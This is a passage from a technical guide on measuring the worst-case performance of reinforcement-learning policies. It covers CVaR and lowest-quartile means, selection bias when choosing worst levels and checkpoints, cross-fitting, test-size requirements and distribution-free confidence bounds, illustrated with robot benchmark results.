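The mean and the true worst case are also coherent, so coherence alone isn't a reason to choose CVaR. Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, shows that among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, CVaR is the smallest that never falls below the percentile at the same level. It therefore changes the percentile as little as possible while making it coherent. This argument has affected practice. Majumdar and Pavone note that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced the percentile with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines on market risk.

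Subadditivity matters less when comparing two policies on one task, because nobody adds their risks together. The bigger problem there is that the percentile doesn't measure how bad the returns below it are. But subadditivity becomes important when a test splits a job into parts. If an episode consists of two deliveries, and each fails independently 20% of the time, separate tests at the 25th percentile will pass both, although 36% of episodes include a failure.

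### Subtracting a penalty for spread

*Beyond Expected Return* proposes a different kind of statistic, the lower confidence bound:

$$\mathrm{LCB}(\pi) = P_\pi - \alpha\,\sigma_\pi.$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the mean return of policy π, $\sigma_\pi$ is a measure of spread, and α is a weight that the user chooses, unrelated to the α in CVaR. The paper's formula for spread is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the distances from the median, although the paper calls it the "mean absolute deviation" in places.

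The bound fails on the paper's opening example if the outcomes take just two values. The egg-burning robot's median return is 100, and its return equals the median on 85% of days, so the median distance from the median is 0. The penalty is therefore 0 for every α, and the bound is 85, the same as for the steady robot. If the good breakfasts varied a little, the deviation would mostly reflect differences among them. The uneven robot, whose return never falls below 70, gets a penalty of 15α. The mean absolute deviation from the mean would have given the egg-burning robot a penalty of 25.5α.

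The researchers chose the median version because a few outliers hardly affect it. That helps when describing typical spread from a small sample, but an evaluator searching for rare failures wants to find those outliers.

The bound can also violate monotonicity, and changing the measure of spread does not fix this. At α = 2, the uneven robot's bound is 85 − 2 × 15 = 55, while a robot that returned 70 every day would have a bound of 70. The uneven robot ranks lower even though it never returns less than 70. Using the standard deviation gives the same result here because it is also 15.

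The experiments compared four algorithms, SAC, TD3, ES and R-ES, on two simulated bodies, Ant and HalfCheetah. ES, an evolution strategy, tests random changes to the network's parameters and moves towards those that raise the return. R-ES is also designed to reduce the standard deviation over 32 repeated evaluations. The researchers added noise to the actions, observations, rewards or parameters, or only varied the starting state. They trained each algorithm ten times per setting and ran every final policy for 256 rollouts.

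On Ant, the two evolution strategies had much less spread than SAC and TD3. With noisy actions, the median absolute deviation was 0.87 for ES and 0.55 for R-ES, against 119 for SAC and 108 for TD3. The paper concludes that evolution strategies were more reproducible under every kind of noise, but on HalfCheetah, TD3 had a smaller deviation than ES in four of the five settings, and SAC had the smallest of all under parameter noise. A very poor policy can also have a small spread. On Ant with parameter noise, R-ES had a deviation of 0.00 and a mean return of 6, compared with about 5,000 in the other settings.

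For Ant with varied starting states, the paper gives the bound with three measures of spread, each with its own α:

| Algorithm | Mean return | Median absolute deviation, α = 2,000 | Interquartile range, α = 20 | Standard deviation, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7,269 | 3,646 | 5,482 | 5,722 |
| ES | 5,306 | 4,627 | 4,803 | 5,202 |
| R-ES | 5,156 | 4,865 | 4,852 | 5,115 |
| TD3 | 4,796 | 2,394 | 1,736 | 3,199 |

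The paper says that the three measures show similar trends, and SAC does lose more than R-ES as α grows with all three. But at the reported values of α, R-ES comes first with the median absolute deviation, and SAC comes first with the other two measures.

The last column also gives evidence about SAC's failures. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers SAC's score by 1,547, so its standard deviation is about 770. Its median absolute deviation is only 1.7, which in a bell-shaped distribution would correspond to a standard deviation of about 2.5. Most of SAC's episodes must therefore have nearly identical returns, with a few very far away. Those few are probably bad, because SAC's median return is 168 points above its mean. If there were just two outcomes, these figures would fit a policy that loses about 3,700 points, half its return, in one episode out of 22. This estimate is rough because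 each figure is an interquartile mean over ten training runs. Still, failures of this kind would barely affect the median absolute deviation but would be visible in a lowest-quartile mean.

### Setting α and the threshold in advance

*Beyond Expected Return* presents choosing α after the runs, when all the statistics are available, as a convenience for users. This is harmless for a user with a known preference, but it lets a researcher comparing methods choose the winner. On Ant with varied starting states, SAC beats R-ES for any α below about 1,300 and loses above it. Researchers can abuse failure thresholds in the same way. With a threshold of 50, the egg-burning robot fails 15% of the time and the uneven robot never fails. With a threshold of 75, the uneven robot fails half of the time and looks worse.

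Chan and colleagues gave their measures few adjustable settings for this reason, and they ask researchers to report those settings and hold them constant. For CVaR, researchers can choose α based on the intended use. For example, a household that cares about the kind of bad day that comes once a week can set α to 1/7. This fraction should not be much larger than the rate of the failures that matter, or good episodes will dilute them, but a smaller fraction requires more test episodes. Researchers who plot the whole curve, as *No Regrets* does, should still state in advance which α their main claim will use.

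A failure threshold needs a reference point, and Marklund and colleagues compare several for their definition of catastrophe. The best achievable return is a poor choice because a policy can fall well short of it and still do good. The worst achievable return is what a capable agent would get if it were trying to do harm, which is far worse than most real catastrophes. Many papers use the return of random actions as their zero point, but what that return means depends on the environment. Random actions barely alter the world in the building game Minecraft but could wreck it in other environments.

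They use the two ends of their own scale instead: the baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$, with no agent deployed, and the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$, for a history unrelated to human preferences. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

In their gridworld example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5. They also cite a simpler definition by Cross and colleagues (2026), which calls performance catastrophic if it is at or below a level ν that the user chooses freely.

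The formula is meant for expected performance, but an evaluator can also use it before testing to set a failure threshold for single episodes. Suppose that without a robot the household makes toast, worth 50, and that a kitchen in a random state is worth −150. At η = 0 the threshold is 50, so any breakfast worse than toast is a failure. At η = 0.1 it is 0.1 × (−150) + 0.9 × 50 = 30, and burned eggs are still a failure. At η = 0.5 it is −50, and only something like a kitchen fire is a failure.

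For many benchmark rewards, the calculation shows that a threshold on the return is the wrong way to define failure. The walking robot from the earlier example earns one point per metre, so it gets a higher return if it falls and breaks after five metres (5) than if it is left switched off (0). The evaluator then has to define failure by the event itself, here the fall, and record it separately in every test episode.

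## Running the test episodes and computing the result

An evaluator makes several choices before computing any statistic, and a mistake in one can change the lowest-quartile mean by more than the difference between two policies. The evaluator can recognise most of these mistakes from the results.

### Freezing the policy

The evaluator first saves the policy and stops all learning in the program, including updates to the network's weights and to the scaling of observations. Many programs rescale each observation using the average and spread of those seen so far, which keep changing unless the evaluator freezes them. *NFQ2.0*, the study of a learned cart-and-pole controller, updated its scaling every ten episodes for the first half of training and then kept it fixed. If the scaling still changes during a test, the returns may drift. The evaluator can check for this by plotting return against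 episode number, or by comparing the average return in the first half of the test with that in the second.

Starting positions can also make episodes depend on each other. In the same study, each episode on the real machine began where the last one had ended, unless the cart had hit the end of the track. A bad ending can then give the next episode a harder start, so failures may cluster, and ten failures in a row are weaker evidence about the policy than ten scattered ones. Drawing each starting position independently avoids this problem.

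### Sampled or deterministic actions

During training, a policy usually picks some actions at random to explore. In a test, it can keep doing so or always take its highest-rated action. The test should match what the deployed system will do.

The cart-and-pole controller picked at least 5% of its actions at random during training but none during testing. In a 400-step episode, 5% is about 20 random actions. An evaluator who forgot to turn off the random actions might record falls that the deployed controller would never have.

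Switching off randomness that the deployed system will have is also a mistake. A policy that samples its actions may eventually wander out of a dead end in a maze, while the deterministic version repeats the same loop until time runs out. If the simulator is deterministic too, every repeat on a level gives the same return, which is easy to spot in the log, and ten repeats provide no more information than one.

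Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared fourteen methods of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, with five training runs per method and robot. They tested each final policy with deterministic actions, but repeats on the same terrain still differed because each episode had its own commanded speed and turning rate. For the test, they turned off the random changes in physics, such as friction and mass, that were used in training for some of the robots. The worst quarter of their test episodes therefore includes difficult terrain but not slippery floors or weak motors.

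### Fixing the levels and removing impossible ones

Every policy in a comparison should face the same levels, because otherwise one may get easier levels than another. The choice of levels can also change which method does best. Gilewicz and colleagues tested methods on random terrain and on a separate set of regular stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks that no method had trained on. On three of the five robots, the best method on easy random terrain was not the best on the separate set. On the robot Barkour, Terrain-CL and ACCEL-LP had similar success rates on random terrain (60.1% and 59.0% of episodes) but not on the separate set (42.8% and 30.1%).

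Even a small share of impossible levels lowers the mean return on the worst quarter of levels much more than the overall mean. Suppose 10% of levels have no solution and a policy always succeeds on the rest. Its overall mean success rate is 0.9, but its mean on the worst quarter of levels is (10 × 0 + 15 × 1)/25 = 0.6. A group of levels on which every policy scores zero is a sign that the test set includes impossible levels.

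In a maze, a program can check whether a path to the goal exists, and *No Regrets* kept only levels that passed such a check. For its tests with several robots, it checked each robot's path separately. This check is weaker because two robots might each have a path but block each other in a corridor.

There is no simple way to check whether a walking robot can solve a level with rough ground. Gilewicz and colleagues counted a level as solvable if any run of any method succeeded on it at least once in a first set of episodes, then used a second set to score every run on the solvable levels. With 14 methods, five runs per method and four episodes per run, each level was attempted 280 times in the first set. On the hardest terrain, the ACCEL method's success rate on the Go2 robot was 4.4% over all levels and 8.6% over the solvable ones. Adding a stronger method to the study would make more levels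 count as solvable and could lower the other methods' scores, so these figures are comparable only within one study.

Individual episodes can also be impossible, because the robots had to end a set distance from the start and a command that includes turning can lead a robot along a curve that never gets that far. A robot that followed every command perfectly would succeed about 95% of the time on Barkour, 70% on Go1 and Go2, and 62% on Spot. The best method's 64.0% on Go1 is close to that limit. Even a perfect robot would average 0 over the worst quarter of *episodes* on Go1, since it would fail about 30% of them.

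### How many levels and how many repeats

If the evaluator cares about the worst episodes and can run only a fixed number of episodes, running each one on a different level usually gives more information than repeating levels. To find the worst *levels*, the evaluator needs several episodes on each level, because a single failure doesn't show whether the level is hard or the policy was unlucky.

Gilewicz and colleagues used 2,048 random levels with eight episodes each, or 16,384 episodes per policy at each difficulty. *No Regrets* used 10,000 levels with ten episodes each, or 100,000 episodes, plus further episodes on the worst levels.

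When each level is repeated too few times, many levels tie. With four episodes, a level's success rate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If a policy succeeds in 5% of episodes overall, at least 80% of the levels have no successes, because every other level has a success rate of at least 0.25. The worst quarter is then an arbitrary selection from these tied levels. Averaging over the whole tied group, with each level given reduced weight, at least keeps the result from depending on how the software sorts ties.

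### Recording every episode

For each episode, the evaluator should save the level, the environment seed, the return, the length, how the episode ended and whether a defined failure occurred. These records are needed because no one can identify a single disastrous episode from averages alone.

The costs in *NFQ2.0* show why an episode's length and ending matter. Each ordinary step had a cost of 0.01, while hitting the end of the track had a cost of 1 and ended the episode. A cart that crashed after ten ordinary steps would have a total cost of 1.1, but one that stayed safely on the track for all 400 steps without ever lifting the pole could reach 4, so the crash would look better by total cost.

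The researchers instead reported the average cost per step, which is 0.10 for the early crash and 0.01 for the safe episode. But a late crash can be hard to see in this average, since a crash after 390 ordinary steps raises it to only 4.9/391 = 0.0125. Neither problem matters if the log records the crash itself.

### Choosing a checkpoint on separate episodes

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. Researchers often save many and report the best, but a checkpoint can score best by luck in the episodes used to choose it.

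*NFQ2.0* trained its controller five times for 500 episodes each and ran one evaluation episode after every training episode. It defined the best policy of a run as the one with the lowest average cost in its evaluation episode. Because this policy was chosen from as many as 500, each evaluated only once, its score probably overstates its quality.

We can calculate the size of this effect for the walking robot from the first section, which returned 100 in one episode out of ten. Suppose training produces 20 checkpoints that all behave like this robot, and each runs one test episode. The chance that at least one scores 100 is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. The researcher will probably choose a checkpoint that scored 100, although all 20 have the same mean return of 68 and lowest-quartile mean of 22.

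This error shows up as a sharp drop in score when researchers run the chosen policy again. To avoid it, they can choose the checkpoint on one set of episodes and report its results on another. They can also decide in advance to test the final policy, as Gilewicz and colleagues did.

### Why the apparent worst levels score too low

The same kind of luck affects the worst quarter of levels. Suppose a policy has a true success rate of 0.5 on every level. The worst quarter should then also score 0.5.

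Now suppose there are 16 levels with four episodes each. The expected results are the same as for four tosses of a fair coin:

| Successes in four episodes | Number of levels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 |

The worst quarter consists of four levels, the one with no successes and three of those with one success. Together they have three successes in 16 episodes, a success rate of 0.1875. The evaluator chose these levels because the policy did badly on them, but it did so only by chance.

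Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of success on each of 1,024 levels and is run for ten episodes per level. The worst 256 levels would typically consist of one with no successes, 10 with one, 45 with two, 120 with three and 80 with four. Together they have 780 successes in 2,560 episodes, a success rate of about 0.30 when the true rate is 0.50. For larger k, running k episodes per level gives an error of about 0.64/√k. The measured rate would still be about 0.44 with 100 episodes per level, and reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 4,000.

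Adding more levels doesn't help, because a quarter of them will always have bad luck. Gilewicz and colleagues simulated this case with 2,000 levels and four episodes each, and got 0.19.

This bias can differ between policies and so reverse their ranking. Suppose a quarter of all levels are staircases. Robot B succeeds 80% of the time on every level, while robot C succeeds 60% of the time on staircases and always elsewhere. The true scores for the worst quarter are 0.80 for B and 0.60 for C. With four episodes per level, B's apparent worst quarter scores about 0.54, because all levels are equally hard for B and the ones that seem worst are just those where it was unlucky. C's apparent worst quarter still scores about 0.60, because C fails only on staircases. The biased calculation therefore ranks C above B.

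None of this applies to the worst quarter of episodes. An episode's return is the quantity being measured, while a level's observed success rate is only an estimate of its true rate. (The lowest-quartile mean of episodes has a different, smaller bias in short tests.)

### Scoring the worst levels on fresh episodes

The remedy is to choose the worst levels using one set of episodes and score the policy on another. *No Regrets* used its ten episodes per level only to find the worst α% of levels, then scored the agent on new episodes on those levels. It did this separately for each training run, so each policy had its own set of worst levels. It reported the mean and standard error over the runs.

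Gilewicz and colleagues used every episode for both purposes, a technique called cross-fitting. They tested each level in two separate passes of four episodes. They ranked the levels on the first pass and scored the worst quarter on the second, then did the reverse and averaged the two results. For example, suppose there are four levels, so the worst quarter is a single level:

| Level | Successes in pass 1 | Successes in pass 2 |
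|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Level 1 is worst in the first pass and scores 0.75 in the second. Level 3 is worst in the second pass and scores 0.5 in the first. The cross-fitted result is the mean of these two scores, 0.625. If the evaluator had ranked and scored the levels on the same pass, the result would have been 0.25 for either pass.

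In the simulation where every level had a true success rate of 0.5, cross-fitting gave 0.49. The expected value is exactly 0.5, and the result of a single simulation of this size would typically differ from it by about 0.01.

However, fresh episodes introduce an error in the other direction when some levels really are harder. With only a few episodes per level, the evaluator will miss some of the hard levels and include easier ones by mistake. Suppose robot D succeeds 40% of the time on staircases, which again are a quarter of all levels, and 80% of the time elsewhere. Its true worst quarter scores 0.40, but the expected results are:

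| Episodes used to choose the levels | Scored on the same episodes | Scored on fresh episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

With four episodes, the cross-fitted result is further from the truth than the biased one, but the two errors always have opposite signs on average. The cross-fitted result is too high on average because levels chosen without looking at the scoring episodes can't have a lower true success rate than the truly worst quarter. When the evaluator ranks and scores on the same episodes, the result is too low on average, because the chosen levels have the lowest *observed* success rate, which is at most the observed rate on the truly worst levels. Reporting both numbers therefore gives readers an approximate lower and upper limit. If the two are far apart, the test needs more repeats.

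Dividing the episodes differently can also help. Two passes of four use eight episodes per level. With the same total, an evaluator could run seven episodes on every level and then four more on the worst quarter. For robot D, this lowers the expected result from 0.53 to 0.49, closer to the true 0.40. But only half as many episodes contribute to the final score, so it varies more from test to test.

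### Whether methods rank differently on their worst levels

The JaxNav result described earlier, where methods with similar averages differed on their worst levels, is one of several comparisons in *No Regrets*. The paper's own method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), trains on levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. The paper compared it with random training levels and with two established ways of selecting levels, PLR and ACCEL. It plots the results as curves:

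| Test | Average over all levels | Worst levels |
|---|---|---|
| JaxNav, one robot | All methods similar, SFL slightly ahead | SFL ahead over a wide range of α |
| Minigrid, a maze task | Most methods solve most levels, SFL slightly ahead | SFL significantly ahead |
| XLand-Minigrid, a task with changing rules | SFL ahead | SFL ahead |

On Minigrid, the result depended on how hard the test levels were. When the researchers halved the maximum number of walls from 60 to 30, the methods performed very similarly, even on their worst levels. On JaxNav, however, SFL kept its lead on easier levels.

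*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) used the same protocol with ten training runs per method. On Minigrid, one version of the paper's method, which chose training levels by regret, did far better than all the others on the worst solvable levels. On XLand-Minigrid and the more complex game Craftax, the results on the worst levels roughly matched the ordinary test results.

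The quadruped benchmark found much less disagreement. These are the methods with the highest mean success rate on the easier random terrain, at a quarter of full difficulty:

| Robot | Best method by mean | Mean success | Worst quarter, cross-fitted | Also best on the worst quarter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | ACCEL-grow | 91.2% | 91.2% | Yes |
| Go1 | ACCEL-LP | 64.0% | 63.7% | Yes |
| Go2 | Terrain-CL | 34.1% | 28.9% | Yes |
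| Barkour | Terrain-CL | 60.1% | 51.9% | Yes |
| Spot | PAIRED+BiBC | 17.9% | 11.8% | No, ACCEL scored 12.5% |

On Go2, all fourteen methods rank in the same order by either measure. On Go1, the top eleven do. On Barkour, two neighbouring methods swap places and two others tie. Spot is the only robot on which the top method changes, and the mean success rates of all methods on Spot were within 3.8 points of each other.

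Gilewicz and colleagues also compared "top groups", each consisting of the best method and all those not significantly worse. On every robot except Spot, every method in the top group for the worst quarter was also in the top group for the mean. They concluded that, on those four robots, methods did not achieve higher averages by performing worse on their hardest levels.

That conclusion is plausible, but four episodes per pass are weak evidence for it. When the evaluator can't reliably identify the hard levels, the cross-fitted result moves towards the mean, and the two rankings tend to agree. On W01-TEK, seven of the fourteen methods scored slightly higher on their "worst" quarter than on average, which is impossible for the true worst quarter. Either the levels were about equally hard for these policies or four episodes were too few to tell them apart.

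On harder terrain, the worst-quarter scores did show a difference that the means did not. At full difficulty on W01-TEK, SFL and a variant of ACCEL called ACCEL-SFL had almost the same mean success rate (40.3% and 40.5%), but they scored 18.3% and 23.6% on their worst quarters.

Both studies take the worst quarter separately for each policy, so two policies with the same score may fail on entirely different levels. Both therefore also compare methods level by level. Gilewicz and colleagues pooled each method's 40 episodes on each level (eight from each of five training runs) and counted the levels on which each method did better. Two identical policies with a true success rate of 0.5 would still differ by about nine percentage points on a typical level, so the researchers compared the average difference with the difference expected from chance alone.

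### What to report

A report on the worst case should include:

- **The sorted returns, or a plot of their cumulative curve.** Readers can then compute any other tail statistic for themselves. For a large test, the full log can go in a separate file.
- **The mean return.** It shows what a policy gave up, if anything, for a better tail.
- **The lowest-quartile mean.** The report should say whether the quarter consists of episodes, levels or training runs. If it consists of levels, readers also need to know whether the scores come from fresh episodes.
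- **The number of failures, with the definition of failure.** "2 of 10 episodes returned less than 50" is more informative than "20%", which could describe two failures in ten or 200 in a thousand.
- **The numbers of levels, episodes per level and training runs, each stated separately.** A total of 16,384 episodes could mean 16,384 levels with one episode each or 2,048 with eight. The report should also say how many levels the evaluator excluded as unsolvable, and by what test.

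## How many test episodes a tail claim needs

If a policy fails in 1% of its episodes, the probability of seeing no failures in 100 test episodes is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The number of test episodes therefore limits what anyone can claim about the tail, whichever statistic they use.

The calculations in this section assume a fixed policy and independent test episodes under unchanging conditions. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* warns that experimenters can break these assumptions by running episodes until they have seen enough good results, or by testing while the lighting changes at sunset. It recommends writing down the number of rollouts and the rule for choosing starting conditions before testing begins.

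### What a clean test proves

With a failure rate of p, all n episodes succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test, the evaluator can reject any p that would have made this result too unlikely, for example less than 5% likely. The largest rate that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 episodes without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 failure-free episodes by the rule, or 299 by the exact calculation.

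*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials. The calculation above gives 86.1%. The survey's figure is lower because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

A good policy can easily fail such a test. A policy that fails once in 200 episodes meets the 1% requirement, but it gets through 299 episodes without a failure only 22% of the time. Even one that fails once in 1,000 episodes passes only 74% of the time. The evaluator can plan a longer test that allows some failures, with 473 episodes if one failure is acceptable and 628 if two are. But the evaluator must choose the length in advance. Planning 299 episodes and extending the test to 473 after a single failure would pass a policy with a 1% failure rate 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

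### Policies A and B in a 100-episode test

Policy A from the earlier example returns 100 in 99% of episodes and −1000 in the rest, while policy B always returns 85. If A fails K times in 100 episodes, its worst 25 episodes consist of K failures and 25 − K good episodes, so its estimated lowest-quartile mean is

$$\frac{-1000K + 100(25-K)}{25} = 100 - 44K.$$

| Failures | Share of tests | A's lowest-quartile mean |
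|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 100 |
| 1 | 37% | 56 |
| 2 | 18% | 12 |
| 3 | 6% | −32 |
| 4 or more | 2% | −76 or less |

The true lowest-quartile mean is 56, so B should rank first. The 37% of tests without a failure wrongly put A first.

A slightly longer test can make the ranking less reliable. With 293 episodes, one failure brings A's lowest-quartile mean below 85, and the chance of a wrong ranking is about 5%. With 300 episodes, one failure leaves that mean at 85.3, so B ranks first only if A fails at least twice, and the chance of a wrong ranking rises to 20%. More episodes eventually help, but when failures are this rare, the ranking can depend on a single episode.

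### An interval for the 25th percentile

A confidence interval for a percentile needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Each return has a 25% chance of falling at or below the true 25th percentile, so the number N that do so in a test of n episodes follows a binomial distribution. (If several returns can tie at the percentile, the interval below is at least as reliable as stated.)

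In 96% of 20-episode tests, between 2 and 9 of the returns fall at or below the true 25th percentile. The percentile then lies between the 2nd and 10th smallest returns, an interval that covers almost half of the list. With 100 episodes, a 95% confidence interval for the percentile runs from about the 17th to the 34th smallest return.

For the robot with returns of 5, 20, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, the interval from the first to the sixth return, 5 to 80, is only a 92% confidence interval for the true 25th percentile. No interval between two of the ten returns can reach 95%, because a ten-episode test has a 0.75¹⁰ = 5.6% chance of containing no return at or below that percentile. The nine software rules' estimates for this list range from 20 to 62.5, well inside the interval.

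The rule of three also applies to lower percentiles. The lowest of 299 returns is at or below the true 1st percentile with 95% confidence, for the same reason that 299 episodes without a failure rule out a 1% failure rate at the same confidence level.

### The standard error of the lowest-quartile mean

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. For CVaR, it is easiest to derive from a formula in Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, which studies repeated choices with uncertain rewards, such as when to plant maize:

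$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_x \Big\{x - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(x-X,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The expectation is the average shortfall below x, and the best choice of x is the α-quantile, which is 60 for the ten returns. The returns of 5 and 20 fall short of 60 by 55 and 40, so the average shortfall over all ten episodes is 9.5. The result is 60 − 9.5/0.25 = 22, the same lowest-quartile mean as before.

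In a large sample, a small error in the quantile hardly matters, because the expression in braces is flat near its maximum. What remains is the error in the average shortfall, so for a smooth distribution

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{\text{standard deviation of } \max(q_\alpha - X,\,0)}{\alpha\sqrt{n}}.$$

For the ten returns, the shortfalls have a standard deviation of 20.3, so the lowest-quartile mean of 22 has a standard error of about 20.3/(0.25 × √10) = 26. The ordinary mean is 68, with a standard error of 10. The large-sample formula isn't reliable with only ten episodes, but ten is clearly too few to measure the tail.

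If returns follow a normal distribution, estimating the mean of the lowest quartile takes 2.03 times as many episodes as estimating the overall mean to the same precision. The factor is 3.7 for the worst 10% and 21 for the worst 1%.

Estimating Policy A's lowest-quartile mean takes 16 times as many episodes as estimating its overall mean equally precisely. All of the policy's variation comes from failures, so the shortfall has the same variance as the return, and dividing by α = 0.25 multiplies the standard error by four. No distribution requires more than 1/α² times as many episodes, because ignoring differences among the good episodes never increases the variance.

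Ranking two policies can take fewer episodes on the lowest-quartile mean than on the mean, even though the lowest-quartile mean is harder to estimate precisely. A and B are 4 points apart on the mean and 29 points apart on the lowest-quartile mean. To get a 95% interval for A that extends no further than B's score, an evaluator needs about 2,900 episodes for the mean and about 880 for the lowest-quartile mean.

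### Why small tests are too favourable

Besides being noisy, the estimated CVaR is too high on average. With four episodes, the lowest-quartile mean is the lowest return. If returns are normally distributed, the lowest of four averages 1.03 standard deviations below the mean, while the true lowest-quartile mean is 1.27 below. In 32% of such tests, none of the four episodes comes from the worst quarter of the true distribution.

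The formula from Baudry and colleagues shows why this happens for every distribution. The estimate uses whichever x gives the highest value on the observed returns, so the choice partly reflects chance in the sample. Averaged over all possible samples, these highest values can't be lower than the true CVaR, which is the highest average that any single x gives.

| Episodes (normal returns) | Average estimate | Error, in standard deviations |
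|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.03 | 0.24 |
| 8 | −1.14 | 0.13 |
| 20 | −1.21 | 0.06 |
| 100 | −1.26 | 0.01 |
| True value | −1.27 | |

The bias shrinks roughly as 1/n, while the standard error shrinks only as 1/√n. With 100 episodes, the standard error is 0.14, and the bias is negligible by comparison.

However, averaging many small tests reduces only the random error. In the earlier example of a 10% CVaR computed from the worst two of 20 episodes, then averaged over 50 such tests, normal returns would give about −1.64 instead of −1.76, and more tests of 20 episodes wouldn't change that. When the tests all concern the same policy, the evaluator should pool the episodes first and compute the CVaR once. The bias also favours whichever policy had fewer test episodes, so compared policies should have equal numbers. (Choosing the worst levels by their observed scores causes a bias in the opposite direction.)

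For policy A, the lowest-quartile mean has almost no bias because 100 − 44K is correct on average, but the estimate from a single test can still be badly wrong.

### Bounds that hold for any distribution

A large-sample standard error can be misleading when the test contains few bad episodes. A distribution-free bound avoids this problem because it holds for every distribution of returns within known limits, but its margin is wide.

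Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved bounds for losses with a known minimum and maximum. For returns, the signs change and the upper and lower bounds trade places. If returns are continuous and always lie between L and U, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \ge \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha - (U-L)\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\alpha n}}.$$

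The hat marks the estimate from the test. In the other direction, Brown's bound has a margin of (U − L)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))/α above the estimate.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, used more of the sample than its CVaR. They relied on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits the error in the whole cumulative distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ (for δ up to 0.5), the true share of returns at or below x exceeds the observed share by no more than

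$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

at every x simultaneously. The worst distribution that fits this condition takes a share ε of episodes from the top of the list and gives them the lowest possible return L. Its CVaR is the guarantee:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}L + \Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha-\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon < \alpha.$$

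Thomas and Learned-Miller write the bound as a longer sum over the sorted data. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) and *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) both obtain it as a special case of more general bounds, which, like the version here, are written as the CVaR of a second distribution.

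If ε is at least α, the guarantee is just L, which the evaluator already knew. At 95% confidence, a test therefore needs at least 24 episodes to give a lower bound above L for the lowest-quartile mean, 150 for the mean of the worst 10%, and about 15,000 for the worst 1%.

Suppose an evaluator knows that returns lie between −1000 and 100, and every test episode returns 100. The last column below uses a simpler method. Before the test, the evaluator decides to count any return below 100 as a failure. The evaluator then uses the rule of three to get an upper bound p on the failure rate and assumes that every failure returns −1000. This gives a guarantee of 100 − 1100p/0.25.

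| Clean episodes | Thomas and Learned-Miller | Failure count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −439 | −30 |
| 1,000 | −70 | 87 |
| 10,000 | 46 | 99 |

All these are 95% lower limits on the lowest-quartile mean. Counting failures gives a much higher limit than DKW because DKW allows the same error everywhere in the distribution, including the middle, where the share of returns below a given value is hardest to estimate. With failure counting, about 880 episodes without a failure are enough to guarantee a lowest-quartile mean above B's 85. The method works less well when returns vary smoothly and there is no natural failure threshold to choose in advance.

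Brown's bound doesn't strictly apply here because the returns aren't continuous. For continuous returns with the same limits, its margin would be 995 points with 100 episodes, compared with 539 for Thomas and Learned-Miller in the table. Thomas and Learned-Miller found their bounds significantly tighter in most of their experiments. But as α shrinks, Brown's margin grows as 1/√α while theirs can grow as 1/α, so on a clean test like this one, Brown's is smaller for any α below about 7%.

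### Why the guarantee needs a lowest possible return

No finite test can rule out all rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10,000 episodes is absent from 99% of 100-episode tests. If it reduces an episode's return by ten million points, it lowers the lowest-quartile mean by 10,000,000 × 0.0001/0.25 = 4,000, and a loss of a billion points would lower the mean by 400,000. Without a limit on the size of the loss, the evaluator can't guarantee any lower bound on the lowest-quartile mean.

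The published version of Thomas and Learned-Miller's paper mistakenly states that the upper bound on loss does not depend on the largest possible loss. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects "largest" to "smallest". The corresponding lower bound on returns therefore requires knowing the lowest possible return but not the highest.

The reward function and the time limit often determine this lowest return. For the cart-and-pole controller, the worst possible 400-step episode is 399 ordinary steps followed by a crash, for a total penalty of 399 × 0.01 + 1 = 4.99. When they don't determine a lowest return, the evaluator can set a floor in advance and count any lower return as equal to it. The guarantee then covers these adjusted returns, and the evaluator should state this in the report.

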